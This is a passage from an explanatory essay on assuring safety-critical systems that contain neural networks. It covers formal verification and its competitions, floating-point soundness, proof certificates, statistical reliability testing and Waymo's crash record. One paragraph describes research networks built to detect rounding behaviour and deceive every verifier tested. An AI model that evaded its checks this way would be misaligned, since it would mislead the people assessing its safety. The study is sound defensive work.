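In the head-on encounter, X contains every combination of distance, angles and speeds within the stated limits, and Y contains every set of scores in which "clear of conflict" is not ranked first. A program called the verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. It either finds one, proves that none exists or runs out of time. The method does not require anyone to understand the weights, so it could provide strong evidence about networks that reviewers cannot interpret.

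### Bounding and splitting

Most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, since each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. If all of it were linear, a standard method called linear programming could quickly settle whether a property holds. But many networks pass each sum z through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z). The ReLU is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. Each case is linear on its own, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of these networks is NP-complete, so verifiers can take exponentially long in the worst case.

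A small example shows how verifiers avoid most of the cases. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),
y = h₁ + h₂.

The property to prove is that y is at most 1. The method that takes the least computation tracks the range of possible values through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it includes the case where h₁ and h₂ both equal 1. That case is impossible, since h₁ is positive only when x₁ is larger than x₂, and h₂ only when x₂ is larger.

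Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, then y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds. Two ReLUs could have required four cases, but here one split determines whether each ReLU is active.

Better bounds can make even that split unnecessary. Let z = x₁ − x₂. When z is between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most the line (z + 1)/2, and max(0, −z) is at most the line (1 − z)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so y is at most 1 for every input. This works where the ranges failed because both lines are written in terms of the same z.

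In a larger network, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs accumulate, so the verifier splits the problem where the bounds on the output are too loose and bounds each part again. It can also pass a part to a constraint solver, which determines whether any input satisfies all the remaining equations and inequalities. Katz and colleagues found that after their verifier had split about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds often fixed all the others as active or inactive.

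### From days to seconds

The head-on property resembles one that Katz and colleagues proved for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's lookup table of advice needed over 2 GB of memory, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. Researchers trained 45 networks as a prototype replacement for the table, and together these needed less than 3 MB. Each network had 300 ReLUs, five inputs and five output scores, the lowest of which marked the best advice. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but this could not rule out bad advice between the simulated points.

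Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on many, and reported 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and five timeouts. They proved on 42 networks, in about eight hours total, that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. A property about distant, slower aircraft was much harder to prove. The proofs for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and the verifier could not settle it for four others. One counterexample showed a network giving advice inconsistent with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

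The same networks are now an easy benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries. Each query covered one property of one network and had a limit of 116 seconds. The properties held in 139 queries and failed in 47. One of the tools, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 queries.

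The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. It uses a graphics processor to propagate straight-line bounds like those in the example, and splits where necessary. The table shows its results on six of the 24 sets of queries.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per query | Held | Failed | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
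| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for small images in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |

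A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. In some of the VGG-16 queries only one pixel changes, while the transformer queries exclude any that a simple method could prove. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which round many of their internal values to +1 or −1.

The 94% also doesn't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a new network, because the competing teams propose many of the queries, vote on which to include, and may tune their tools to each set. But coverage is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the previous year's main track had 16 sets of queries.

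### Properties of aircraft and properties of images

The ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of encounters. Other queries concern the worst-case error of a network that predicts power flows in a grid. Still others require the predicted remaining life of an aircraft part to fall within an expected range.

Most of the image queries test robustness to small changes, so X is a small neighbourhood of one test image. In the transformer queries, each pixel value can change by 1/255 of its full range, which a person would not notice. In another set, a camera moves through a room by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner settled 99 of those 100 queries and proved 93.

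One set comes closer to the crane's detector. It uses images of 52 by 52 pixels and a much reduced version of YOLOv2, the object detector that the patterned T-shirt defeated. The property is that at least one of the network's boxes still detects the same object after a small change to the image. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 queries. This is progress on detection, but the property does not cover a worker whom the network missed in the original image.

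Developers can train a network to make such proofs easier, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues tested networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. One classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, and for 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer stayed correct when every pixel value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% of the images correctly and was provably robust to those changes on 35.5%. These tests allowed 1,000 seconds per image, and some queries still timed out.

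### The property and the inputs

A proof is useful only if the system needs the property being proved. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the behaviour was acceptable. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn instruction they could favour another turn even when the other aircraft was far away. At least 35 of the 47 failures in the 2026 results therefore violate a requirement that the system did not need. Leaving out a property that the system does need is more dangerous, because no failed check will reveal the omission.

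Real inputs can also fall outside X. For ACAS Xu, an ordinary program can compare five numbers with their limits during flight and disregard the proof whenever one is out of range. The program cannot detect that a sensor has reported the wrong distance, but engineers already have methods for handling sensor errors. The problem is much harder for images. If the crane's developers proved robustness around each of 10,000 test images, the next image from the yard would almost certainly lie outside every neighbourhood, and no proof would apply to it. Even on a clear day with nobody about, sensor noise and the light would have changed some pixels by more than the permitted amount. The developers could still argue that robustness on the test images makes robustness on similar images likely, but that argument is statistical and depends on how they chose the test images.

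A better choice of X can help. One set of queries in the competition concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera. Its designers put a second network in front of it, which was trained to generate the camera's view from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands, and X can cover a range of positions on the taxiway. Nine tools settled all 60 queries. But the proof covers only the views that the second network can generate, and someone has to show that these resemble the images the real camera will capture.

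### The network that runs

Verifiers usually assume that a network computes with exact numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't store 100,000,001 exactly. The sum 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the computer subtracts 100,000,000 before adding 1. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order from the machine the engineers used for the proof, and so get a different result.

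Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this by building networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. The networks misled every verifier tested. They were designed to deceive, so the result does not show that ordinary training produces dangerous differences. The result matters more if an operator obtains weights from a supplier it cannot fully trust. The bit-by-bit comparison of installed memory with the approved weights would not reveal the deception, because the weights are the same in both places.

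Rounding also affects what counts as a counterexample. The competition's organisers used to tolerate small violations of a query's limits, so one tool could prove a property while another earned points for a counterexample to it. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within X. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample does not count against a tool that proved the property.

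More mundane differences arise when engineers convert a network from the program that trained it into the format that a verifier reads. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, list mismatches such as those in preprocessing and the padding at image edges. A proof about the converted network may be valid and still not apply to the one in service. TorchLean addresses this by defining the network once in Lean and using that definition for both running and verifying the network. Lean is a language in which a small program checks every step of a proof. TorchLean can also represent 32-bit rounding explicitly. However, the fast routines for graphics processors remain outside the proof, and George and colleagues label them as such.

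Another approach is to verify the network's code with tools designed for ordinary software, which already model rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) investigate this in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. They say that developers must prove a network's software implementation correct before using it in a safety-critical system.

### Errors in verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs with faults of their own. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools at least once gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did this once, and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, did it 94 times. The worst tool did it 955 times, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

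These counts may miss some errors, because the organisers accept a tool's report that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties held and received full marks, whereas α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT may have been right every time, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most queries with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. Another entrant, SobolBox, searches for extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if the extremes it finds are acceptable. The scoring treats these answers the same as proofs, although they are test results and the tool's developer describes them as unsound.

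To expose such errors, the competition includes a set of queries with counterexamples planted where the usual searches are unlikely to find them. These queries revealed one error by the winner and eight by NeuralSAT. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents ProveSound, a tool for checking the methods behind verifiers. But a mature verifier is a large library that runs on several platforms, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying one directly as close to infeasible.

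The alternative is to check each answer. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network. When a property holds, the verifier has to supply a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check. In the small example, a certificate would have two branches. For x₁ ≥ x₂, a counterexample would need y = x₁ − x₂ to be greater than 1. But adding the limits x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0 gives x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, a contradiction. The other branch is the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped. The checker only has to confirm that the branches cover every case and that the additions are correct.

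*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the general form of the certificate as a tree that repeats the verifier's splits. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers for combining the inequalities into a contradiction. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as exact fractions. Rounding can then prevent the verifier from finding a certificate, but it cannot make a false certificate pass.

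Certificates can be very large. In 2017, one ACAS Xu property took about 550,000 splits on a single network, and each split adds a branch to the certificate. Many verifiers simplify the network first to save time, but most certificate formats cannot represent this step. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), which describes work in progress, proposes a certificate in two parts. One part proves the property for the simplified network, and the other proves that the simplified network covers everything the original can do.

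Only a handful of verifiers produce certificates. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the newest, which writes certificates in a standard format for an independent checker. It produced valid certificates in the vast majority of the paper's tests. The competition does not yet require certificates, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

With a certificate, an assessor could confirm a supplier's proof without trusting the supplier's verifier. The assessor would still have to trust the program that checks the certificate, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. This checker is small enough for other teams to write their own versions in different languages, and researchers have formally verified one such checker. But a certificate cannot correct a badly chosen property, and one that uses exact arithmetic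 does not cover rounding in the installed network.

### Proving the whole loop

A network can have every property proved of it and still be part of an unsafe system. Suppose a network sets the speed at which a crane moves its load towards a wall, and engineers prove that the speed in metres per second never exceeds half the remaining distance in metres. If the network updates the speed every second and the crane responds at once, the load covers at most half the remaining distance before the next update, so it never reaches the wall. If the same network updates the speed only every three seconds, the proof still holds, but the load can move fast enough to cover one and a half times the remaining distance between updates, so it can hit the wall.

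Engineers can avoid this by proving a property of the whole loop, which includes the network, the machine it controls and the delays between them. One method is to find a set S of safe states and prove that a system in S will still be in S after the next step. This single proof covers a run of any length that starts in S. In the crane example, S contains every state in which some distance remains, and the proof works with one-second updates but fails with three-second updates.

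The 2026 competition had twelve queries of this kind, about standard control problems whose state consists of two to six numbers. Three tools settled all of them, and half the properties held. For another 80 queries, tools had to prove or refute that a controller steers a simplified quadrotor drone back towards a stable state. Two tools settled all 80, proving 68 and refuting 12. To make the problem manageable, the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. The proofs cover only that approximation, so an engineer would have to bound its error before applying them to a real drone.

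These successes involve few variables. For ACAS Xu, the corresponding question is whether following the networks' advice prevents collisions, which Katz and colleagues left to future work. For a camera-based system, the loop also includes whatever the camera might see. The taxiing queries offer a partial solution. They check that the steering network's output stays within a stated margin of the values given by a set of simple linear formulas. Engineers can then analyse the loop using the formulas and the margin in place of the network, but only for views that the image-generating network can produce.

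### Verifiers and proofs written by AI

Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, is a verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It settled 3,108 queries, 56 fewer than the winner, and returned no wrong answers that the organisers could detect. A regulator who relies on evidence about how people developed a tool would have little to examine. If Vibecheck produced certificates, an assessor would have much less need to know who or what wrote it.

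AI systems also write proofs about software. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) covers the short programs that do a network's arithmetic on a graphics processor, the part that George and colleagues left outside their proofs. It uses TorchLean to compare AI-written programs with the calculations they should perform, in 32-bit arithmetic. An automatic solver handles the easier proofs, and an AI agent attempts the rest. A small conventional program translates the code into Lean, so nobody has to trust an AI system's account of what the code does. The translation covers only part of the programming language.

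*A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) concerns a method for learning simple state machines. People wrote the core of the proof, and a coding agent later added the theorems showing that the finished program gives correct results. Lean checked all the proofs, and the researchers reviewed every change.

AI helps most where proofs have mainly required human labour. A proof about a network consists mostly of thousands of case splits, which a verifier already finds by itself. AI can help by writing faster verifiers, but the worst cases will still take exponentially long. For ordinary code, people have had to write much of the proof by hand, so reducing that work could make it practical to verify far more of the conventional software around a network. Guards are good candidates because they are simpler and engineers can state what they must do.

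People still have to check that each theorem expresses the intended property. An AI system might prove that the crane's software sends a stop command within 0.2 seconds whenever the scanner reports an object less than 3.7 metres away. Lean would accept a correct proof of this, but a reviewer would have to notice that the theorem doesn't cover a person the scanner fails to report, which might happen in heavy rain.

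## How much can testing show?

Tests run the installed system in its real surroundings, so they cover the sensors, rounding and weather that proofs tend to leave out. For example, nobody can prove that the crane's scanner will detect a person in heavy rain, but a team can test it in heavy rain. However, testers see only a sample of the situations the system will meet, and they need statistics to draw conclusions about the rest.

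### Counting tests without a failure

In statistical testing, the team draws its tests at random from the operational profile. Suppose the system's pfd is p. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so if the tests are independent, the probability that all n of them pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the pfd is worse than p, this probability is lower still. So if every test passes and (1 − p)ⁿ is at most α, either the pfd is better than p or the team has seen a result that had a probability of at most α. Statisticians call this rejecting a pfd of p or worse at confidence 1 − α. The number of tests needed is

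n = ln α / ln(1 − p), or roughly −ln α / p when p is small.

For ONR's limit of 10⁻⁴, this gives 46,050 tests at 99% confidence and 29,956 at 95%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes about 54% more tests, while a pfd ten times lower takes ten times as many.

Running 46,050 tests on a reactor trip system takes 32 days at one simulated demand a minute. The crane is harder to test. People come near the load about twice a day, so waiting for 46,050 natural approaches would take 63 years. The testers would have to stage most of the approaches, and people who know they are in a trial may move differently from people who have wandered into the yard.

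A single failure changes the arithmetic. The probability of at most one failure in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

and for a pfd of 10⁻⁴ this falls to 1% only at about 66,400 tests. If the team stops at 46,050 with one failure, its confidence in 10⁻⁴ drops from 99% to 94%. The team also has to choose its plan beforehand. If it meant to stop at 46,050 and continues to 66,400 only because it saw a failure, a system with a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁴ gets a second chance, and passes 1.6% of the time instead of 1%.

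In practice, engineers would correct a known fault in a trip system, which would give them a different program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction can make a program. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure. On a strict view, failure-free running from before the correction no longer counts.

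### Very low failure rates

Testing alone cannot support the most demanding claims, as the 115,000 years for an airliner's critical systems showed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see one failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

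There is a case for such targets. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at the airliner's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

The waiting time depends heavily on how often the system receives an input in service. Butler and Finelli calculated it for the same ten-hour target, assuming each test takes a tenth of a second.

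| Inputs in service | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| Ten per second | 1.14 million years |
| One per minute | 1,900 years |
| One per hour | 32 years |
| One per day | 1.3 years |
| One per month | 16 days |

This is why protection systems suit statistical testing well. A trip system may go months without a demand in operation, but testers can supply the next one immediately. The figures in the last rows are optimistic, however, because systems that receive few inputs usually take longer to process each one. A car's detector is at the other end of the table because it receives ten or more images every second.

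Engineers can also correct faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement, but the returns diminish. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and removing the others takes longer and helps less. After the 40th failure of a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After the 130th, it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one experimental program and found that its engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the ten-hour target. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

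Butler and Finelli also assumed that nobody could afford to test more than about ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant computer. A company could now run a million simulated copies in data centres and complete 1.14 million years of simulated flight in a little over a year. But if the simulator misrepresented one flight in a million in a way that mattered, the error could hide failures a thousand times more frequent than the target allows.

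*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the general industrial standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its top integrity level, even though the standard recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Adding evidence from before the tests

An assessor who has seen a clean static analysis and a careful development process has reason to expect few faults before testing begins. The count of passed tests leaves this knowledge out, but Bayesian inference can take it into account. The assessor expresses these earlier beliefs about the pfd as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results.

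Choosing the prior is difficult because nobody can say exactly how likely a pfd of 3 × 10⁻⁵ is compared with one of 4 × 10⁻⁵. Conservative Bayesian inference removes the need to choose one. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable result.

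Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that a trip program is fault-free, and has no view about how bad it is otherwise. The program then passes 1,000 tests. If the other 10% of the probability sits at a pfd of x, the expected pfd after the tests is

0.1 × x(1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁰ / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁰].

A very small x adds little risk, and a large x would almost certainly have produced a failure. The worst value lies in between, at about one in a thousand, and gives an expected pfd of 3.9 × 10⁻⁵. The expected pfd is also the probability that the program fails on its next demand. Without the prior, 1,000 passed tests support a pfd no better than about 5 × 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. (The two figures measure different things, but the gain is clearly large.)

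The method is conservative about everything except the assessor's beliefs, which it takes as given. If the assessor should have been only 50% confident that the program was fault-free, the worst-case figure is 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, seven times higher. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues accept in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that such judgements will remain part of safety cases, because much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge.

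One failure in testing would invalidate this argument, because it proves that the program has a fault and the assessor has not said how unreliable a faulty program might be. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that with some priors of this kind, even an infinite run of later successes would not restore the claim. To avoid this, the assessor needs to state more detailed beliefs at the start.

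An assessor can seldom claim any confidence that a learned detector is fault-free. Adelard's 2021 report for ONR suggested conservative Bayesian inference to support claims about AI when test data is limited, but also noted that the best object detectors rarely exceeded 0.9 for precision and recall on single images. Detectors have improved since then, but an assessor who expects one to miss some people cannot have any confidence that it is fault-free. Exceptions include small networks for which engineers can check every input.

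The assessor could state a weaker belief, for example that the pfd is probably below some limit. The table shows the worst-case expected pfd after failure-free tests for three priors.

| The assessor is 90% confident that | After 1,000 tests | After 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| The component is fault-free | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Its pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.04 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Its pfd is at most 10⁻³ | 1.04 × 10⁻³ | 1.00 × 10⁻³ |

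With the weaker priors, the worst-case expected pfd never falls below the limit that the assessor chose, however many tests the component passes. An assessor who believes that the pfd is at most 10⁻³ has not ruled out that it is exactly 10⁻³, and the method takes that possibility as the worst case. The 1,000 tests are still useful, because they lower the worst-case expected pfd from about 0.1. But a claim below the assessor's limit would require a more detailed prior, and it is hard to see what evidence about a trained detector would justify one.

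### Doubt about accepted claims

A safety claim may be wrong even if a regulator has accepted it. In *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025) cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a recent example. They argue that in early operation, the accident probability anyone can reasonably claim is much higher than the figure the regulator accepted. This probability depends heavily on the chance that the accepted figure is wrong, and it falls as the system runs without accidents.

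Suppose a regulator accepts a rate of 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour and is 99% sure that the argument for that rate is sound. If the argument is unsound and nobody knows anything else about the system, the system might be certain to have an accident in its first hour. The reasonable bound on the probability of an accident in that hour is therefore about one in a hundred. After 10,000 hours without an accident, the worst-case bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, still nearly 400 times the accepted rate.

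Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recommend also supporting a more modest "fall-back" claim that would hold even if the main one failed. If the assessors could be sure that the rate was no worse than 10⁻⁵ per hour in any event, the bound would be about 10⁻⁷ from the first hour. For a system with a learned component, an assured guard could support such a claim. A fall-back claim helps only if the mistake that undermines the main argument does not also undermine the argument for the fall-back.

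### What the tests have to be like

All these results depend on assumptions about how the tests relate to the component's later use. Testers of a conventional trip system can often meet these assumptions, at least approximately, but every one of them is harder to meet for a learned component.

The tests must follow the operational profile. Suppose the crane's detector misses a person on one approach in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at night. If 1% of the test approaches are at night, its measured pfd is about 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the site brings in a night shift and 10% of real approaches are at night, the pfd is 1.1 × 10⁻³, more than five times as high, even though the detector is the same. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought it impossible to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the stress an environment puts on software.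 For the crane, the testers would also need to know how often every combination of weather, clothing and posture occurs.

The tests must also be independent of one another, which successive video frames are not. In a pedestrian-tracking benchmark that Adelard described, one program missed 24% of the appearances of people in individual frames. If its misses had been independent, a person in view for ten frames would have had about one chance in 40,000 of being missed in at least nine of them. But the program lost 22% of the people for more than four-fifths of the time they were in view.

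Such clustering can greatly reduce the value of a large test set. Suppose the crane's testers have 46,000 frames without a miss, from 460 videos of 100 frames each. If the detector either sees the person throughout a video or misses them throughout, the team has only 460 tests, which support a claimed failure rate no lower than one in 100. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. It uses conservative Bayesian inference so that assessors can drop the assumption of independence and accept a weaker result.

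The test set must be new to the developers as well as to the network. If they retrain on the images the detector got wrong and then test on the same images again, a perfect score shows only that the detector has learned those images. Even fresh tests may not be enough if the developers repeat the process until a detector passes. A detector with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ has a 1% chance of passing 46,050 tests without a failure. If a company builds 100 such detectors, gives each a new set of 46,050 tests and submits any that passes, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. An assessor who sees only the successful campaign would report 99% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴, so the safety case needs a record of the failed attempts.

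Conditions must also stay as they were during testing. A yard can change gradually as the site switches to new lighting or container colours, and the effect may take a long time to appear in the operating record. If drift raised the pfd from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, the first failure would come after 500 days on average at two approaches a day. An environment monitor might give an earlier warning, but it could not estimate the new pfd.

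Finally, the tests must have been run on the network now in service. Retraining is like Littlewood and Strigini's uncertain correction, except that it can alter the answer to every input. If the site retrained the detector each month and counted only the approaches since the last retraining, it would have about 60. Sixty successes support a pfd no better than 7% at 99% confidence. The developers could argue that the new version is probably no worse than the old one and use the old results as prior evidence, but they would need a reason to believe it. Good results from the new version on the old tests would help most if the developers had kept those tests out of the retraining.

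All of this assumes that the testers can tell when an output is wrong, which for images usually depends on human labels.

### Building an estimate from small regions

One way to get more out of each labelled image is to examine the network's behaviour around it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, combine such local checks with the operational profile. They measure the probability that a classifier gets a random input wrong, a close relative of the pfd. In outline, the method divides the possible inputs into small regions and calculates

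Σ (probability that an input falls in the region) × (probability of a wrong answer there).

A density estimate fitted to operational data gives the first probability, and robustness checks give the second. The checks have to compare the network's answers in each region with the right answer, because a useless classifier can also be robust.

This works only if each region has a single right answer. Zhao and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that, in several image datasets, images with different labels were always at least a certain distance apart. Half that distance was typically three to seven times the radius that robustness studies use. A small region around a labelled image should therefore contain only images that deserve the same label, so one human judgement can cover them all. However, the finding describes only the images in those datasets. A real camera can also record someone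 almost completely hidden behind a container, where a few pixels determine whether anyone is visible.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the crane's testers need only three regions, each much larger than the method would really use.

| Region | Share of approaches | Failures within the region | Contribution to the pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, clear weather | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Upright, heavy rain | 9% | 1 in 1,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
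| Crouching by a container | 1% | 1 in 5 | 2 × 10⁻³ |

The total pfd is 2.1 × 10⁻³, and about 95% of it comes from crouching people. Developers can use this breakdown to decide where to work, which they could not do with a single accuracy figure. The total also depends heavily on the estimate that 1% of people crouch, and nearly triples if the true share is 3%.

Real images need far more regions. Even with only two brightness levels per pixel, grey images of 52 by 52 pixels divide into about 10⁸¹⁴ regions. Nobody can check them all, so any estimate has to rest on a sample, which again may not represent real use. The method also treats successive inputs as independent.

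Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the approach on benchmark datasets and on a simulated underwater vehicle that carries out surveys and inspections. They derived a requirement for the vehicle's classifier from a safety target for the whole vehicle. A simulator suits the approach because it can supply plenty of images from a known environment. An operator at sea would have to estimate the profile from whatever the vehicle had recorded.

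Even so, the method improves on ordinary accuracy testing. A test-set score also estimates reliability, but it assumes that the test set matches the operational profile, which Zhao and colleagues say is rarely true. Their method requires the assessor to state the profile, so a reviewer can challenge it.

### 271 million miles without a driver

Driverless cars have produced the most operating evidence of any safety-critical system with learned components. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for where its cars drive most. The comparison includes crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault and excludes freeways.

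| Crashes involving | Waymo crashes | Per million miles | 95% interval | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.03 | 0.21 |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions, and the intervals come from applying its stated statistical method, the exact Poisson interval, to those counts. Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. Even the upper end of the interval for serious crashes is about 15% of the human rate.

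The human figures are less certain than the Waymo figures. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74% instead of 82%. The human drivers also include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo has therefore shown that its cars crash less than the existing mix of drivers, but not necessarily less than a careful, sober driver. The company has an interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data so that outsiders can repeat the calculation, and its crash counts come from reports that federal rules require.

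The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Even if a fleet had no fatal crash in 271.3 million miles, we could conclude from the formula for failure-free tests only that its rate was below 1.1 per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence. The death rate on American roads is a little over one per 100 million miles, so even a record with no fatal crashes would barely distinguish the fleet's rate from the national one.

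The low rate of serious injuries makes a low death rate likely, but the proportion of serious crashes that kill someone may differ for driverless cars. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about crashes that people cause, but it cannot reveal any new kind of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

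Waymo's figures also pool the miles from all its software releases, because splitting the data would leave too little for each. Recent releases count for more, since the fleet has grown, but the figures are still an average, and a recent release could be worse than that average. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could check a new release against the human rate for serious crashes fairly quickly. About 14 million miles without a serious crash would be enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the release's rate is no higher than the human rate. The same check for deaths would take about 250 million miles without one, which is close to the fleet's total so far.

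Waymo has the largest operating record available, but it approves new releases based on a separate safety framework and a safety case, not on mileage. It uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

Results also vary between cities. Waymo's cars had 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles and 90% fewer in San Francisco, so the company could not apply one city's percentage to the next. A small record can also be misleading. Waymo's table gives a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta because the cars had none in 8.6 million miles. But human drivers would have had about two over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

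Some new cities will also have conditions that the data barely cover. None of the cities in the data gets much snow, but in July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon begin driving without a specialist on board in Denver, where snow is common. It was also starting to test its software on a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist present. The 271 million miles are a good reason to expect competent driving in Denver on a dry day, but they contain almost no evidence about how the software would handle a snow-covered junction.

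### Systems that recognise a test

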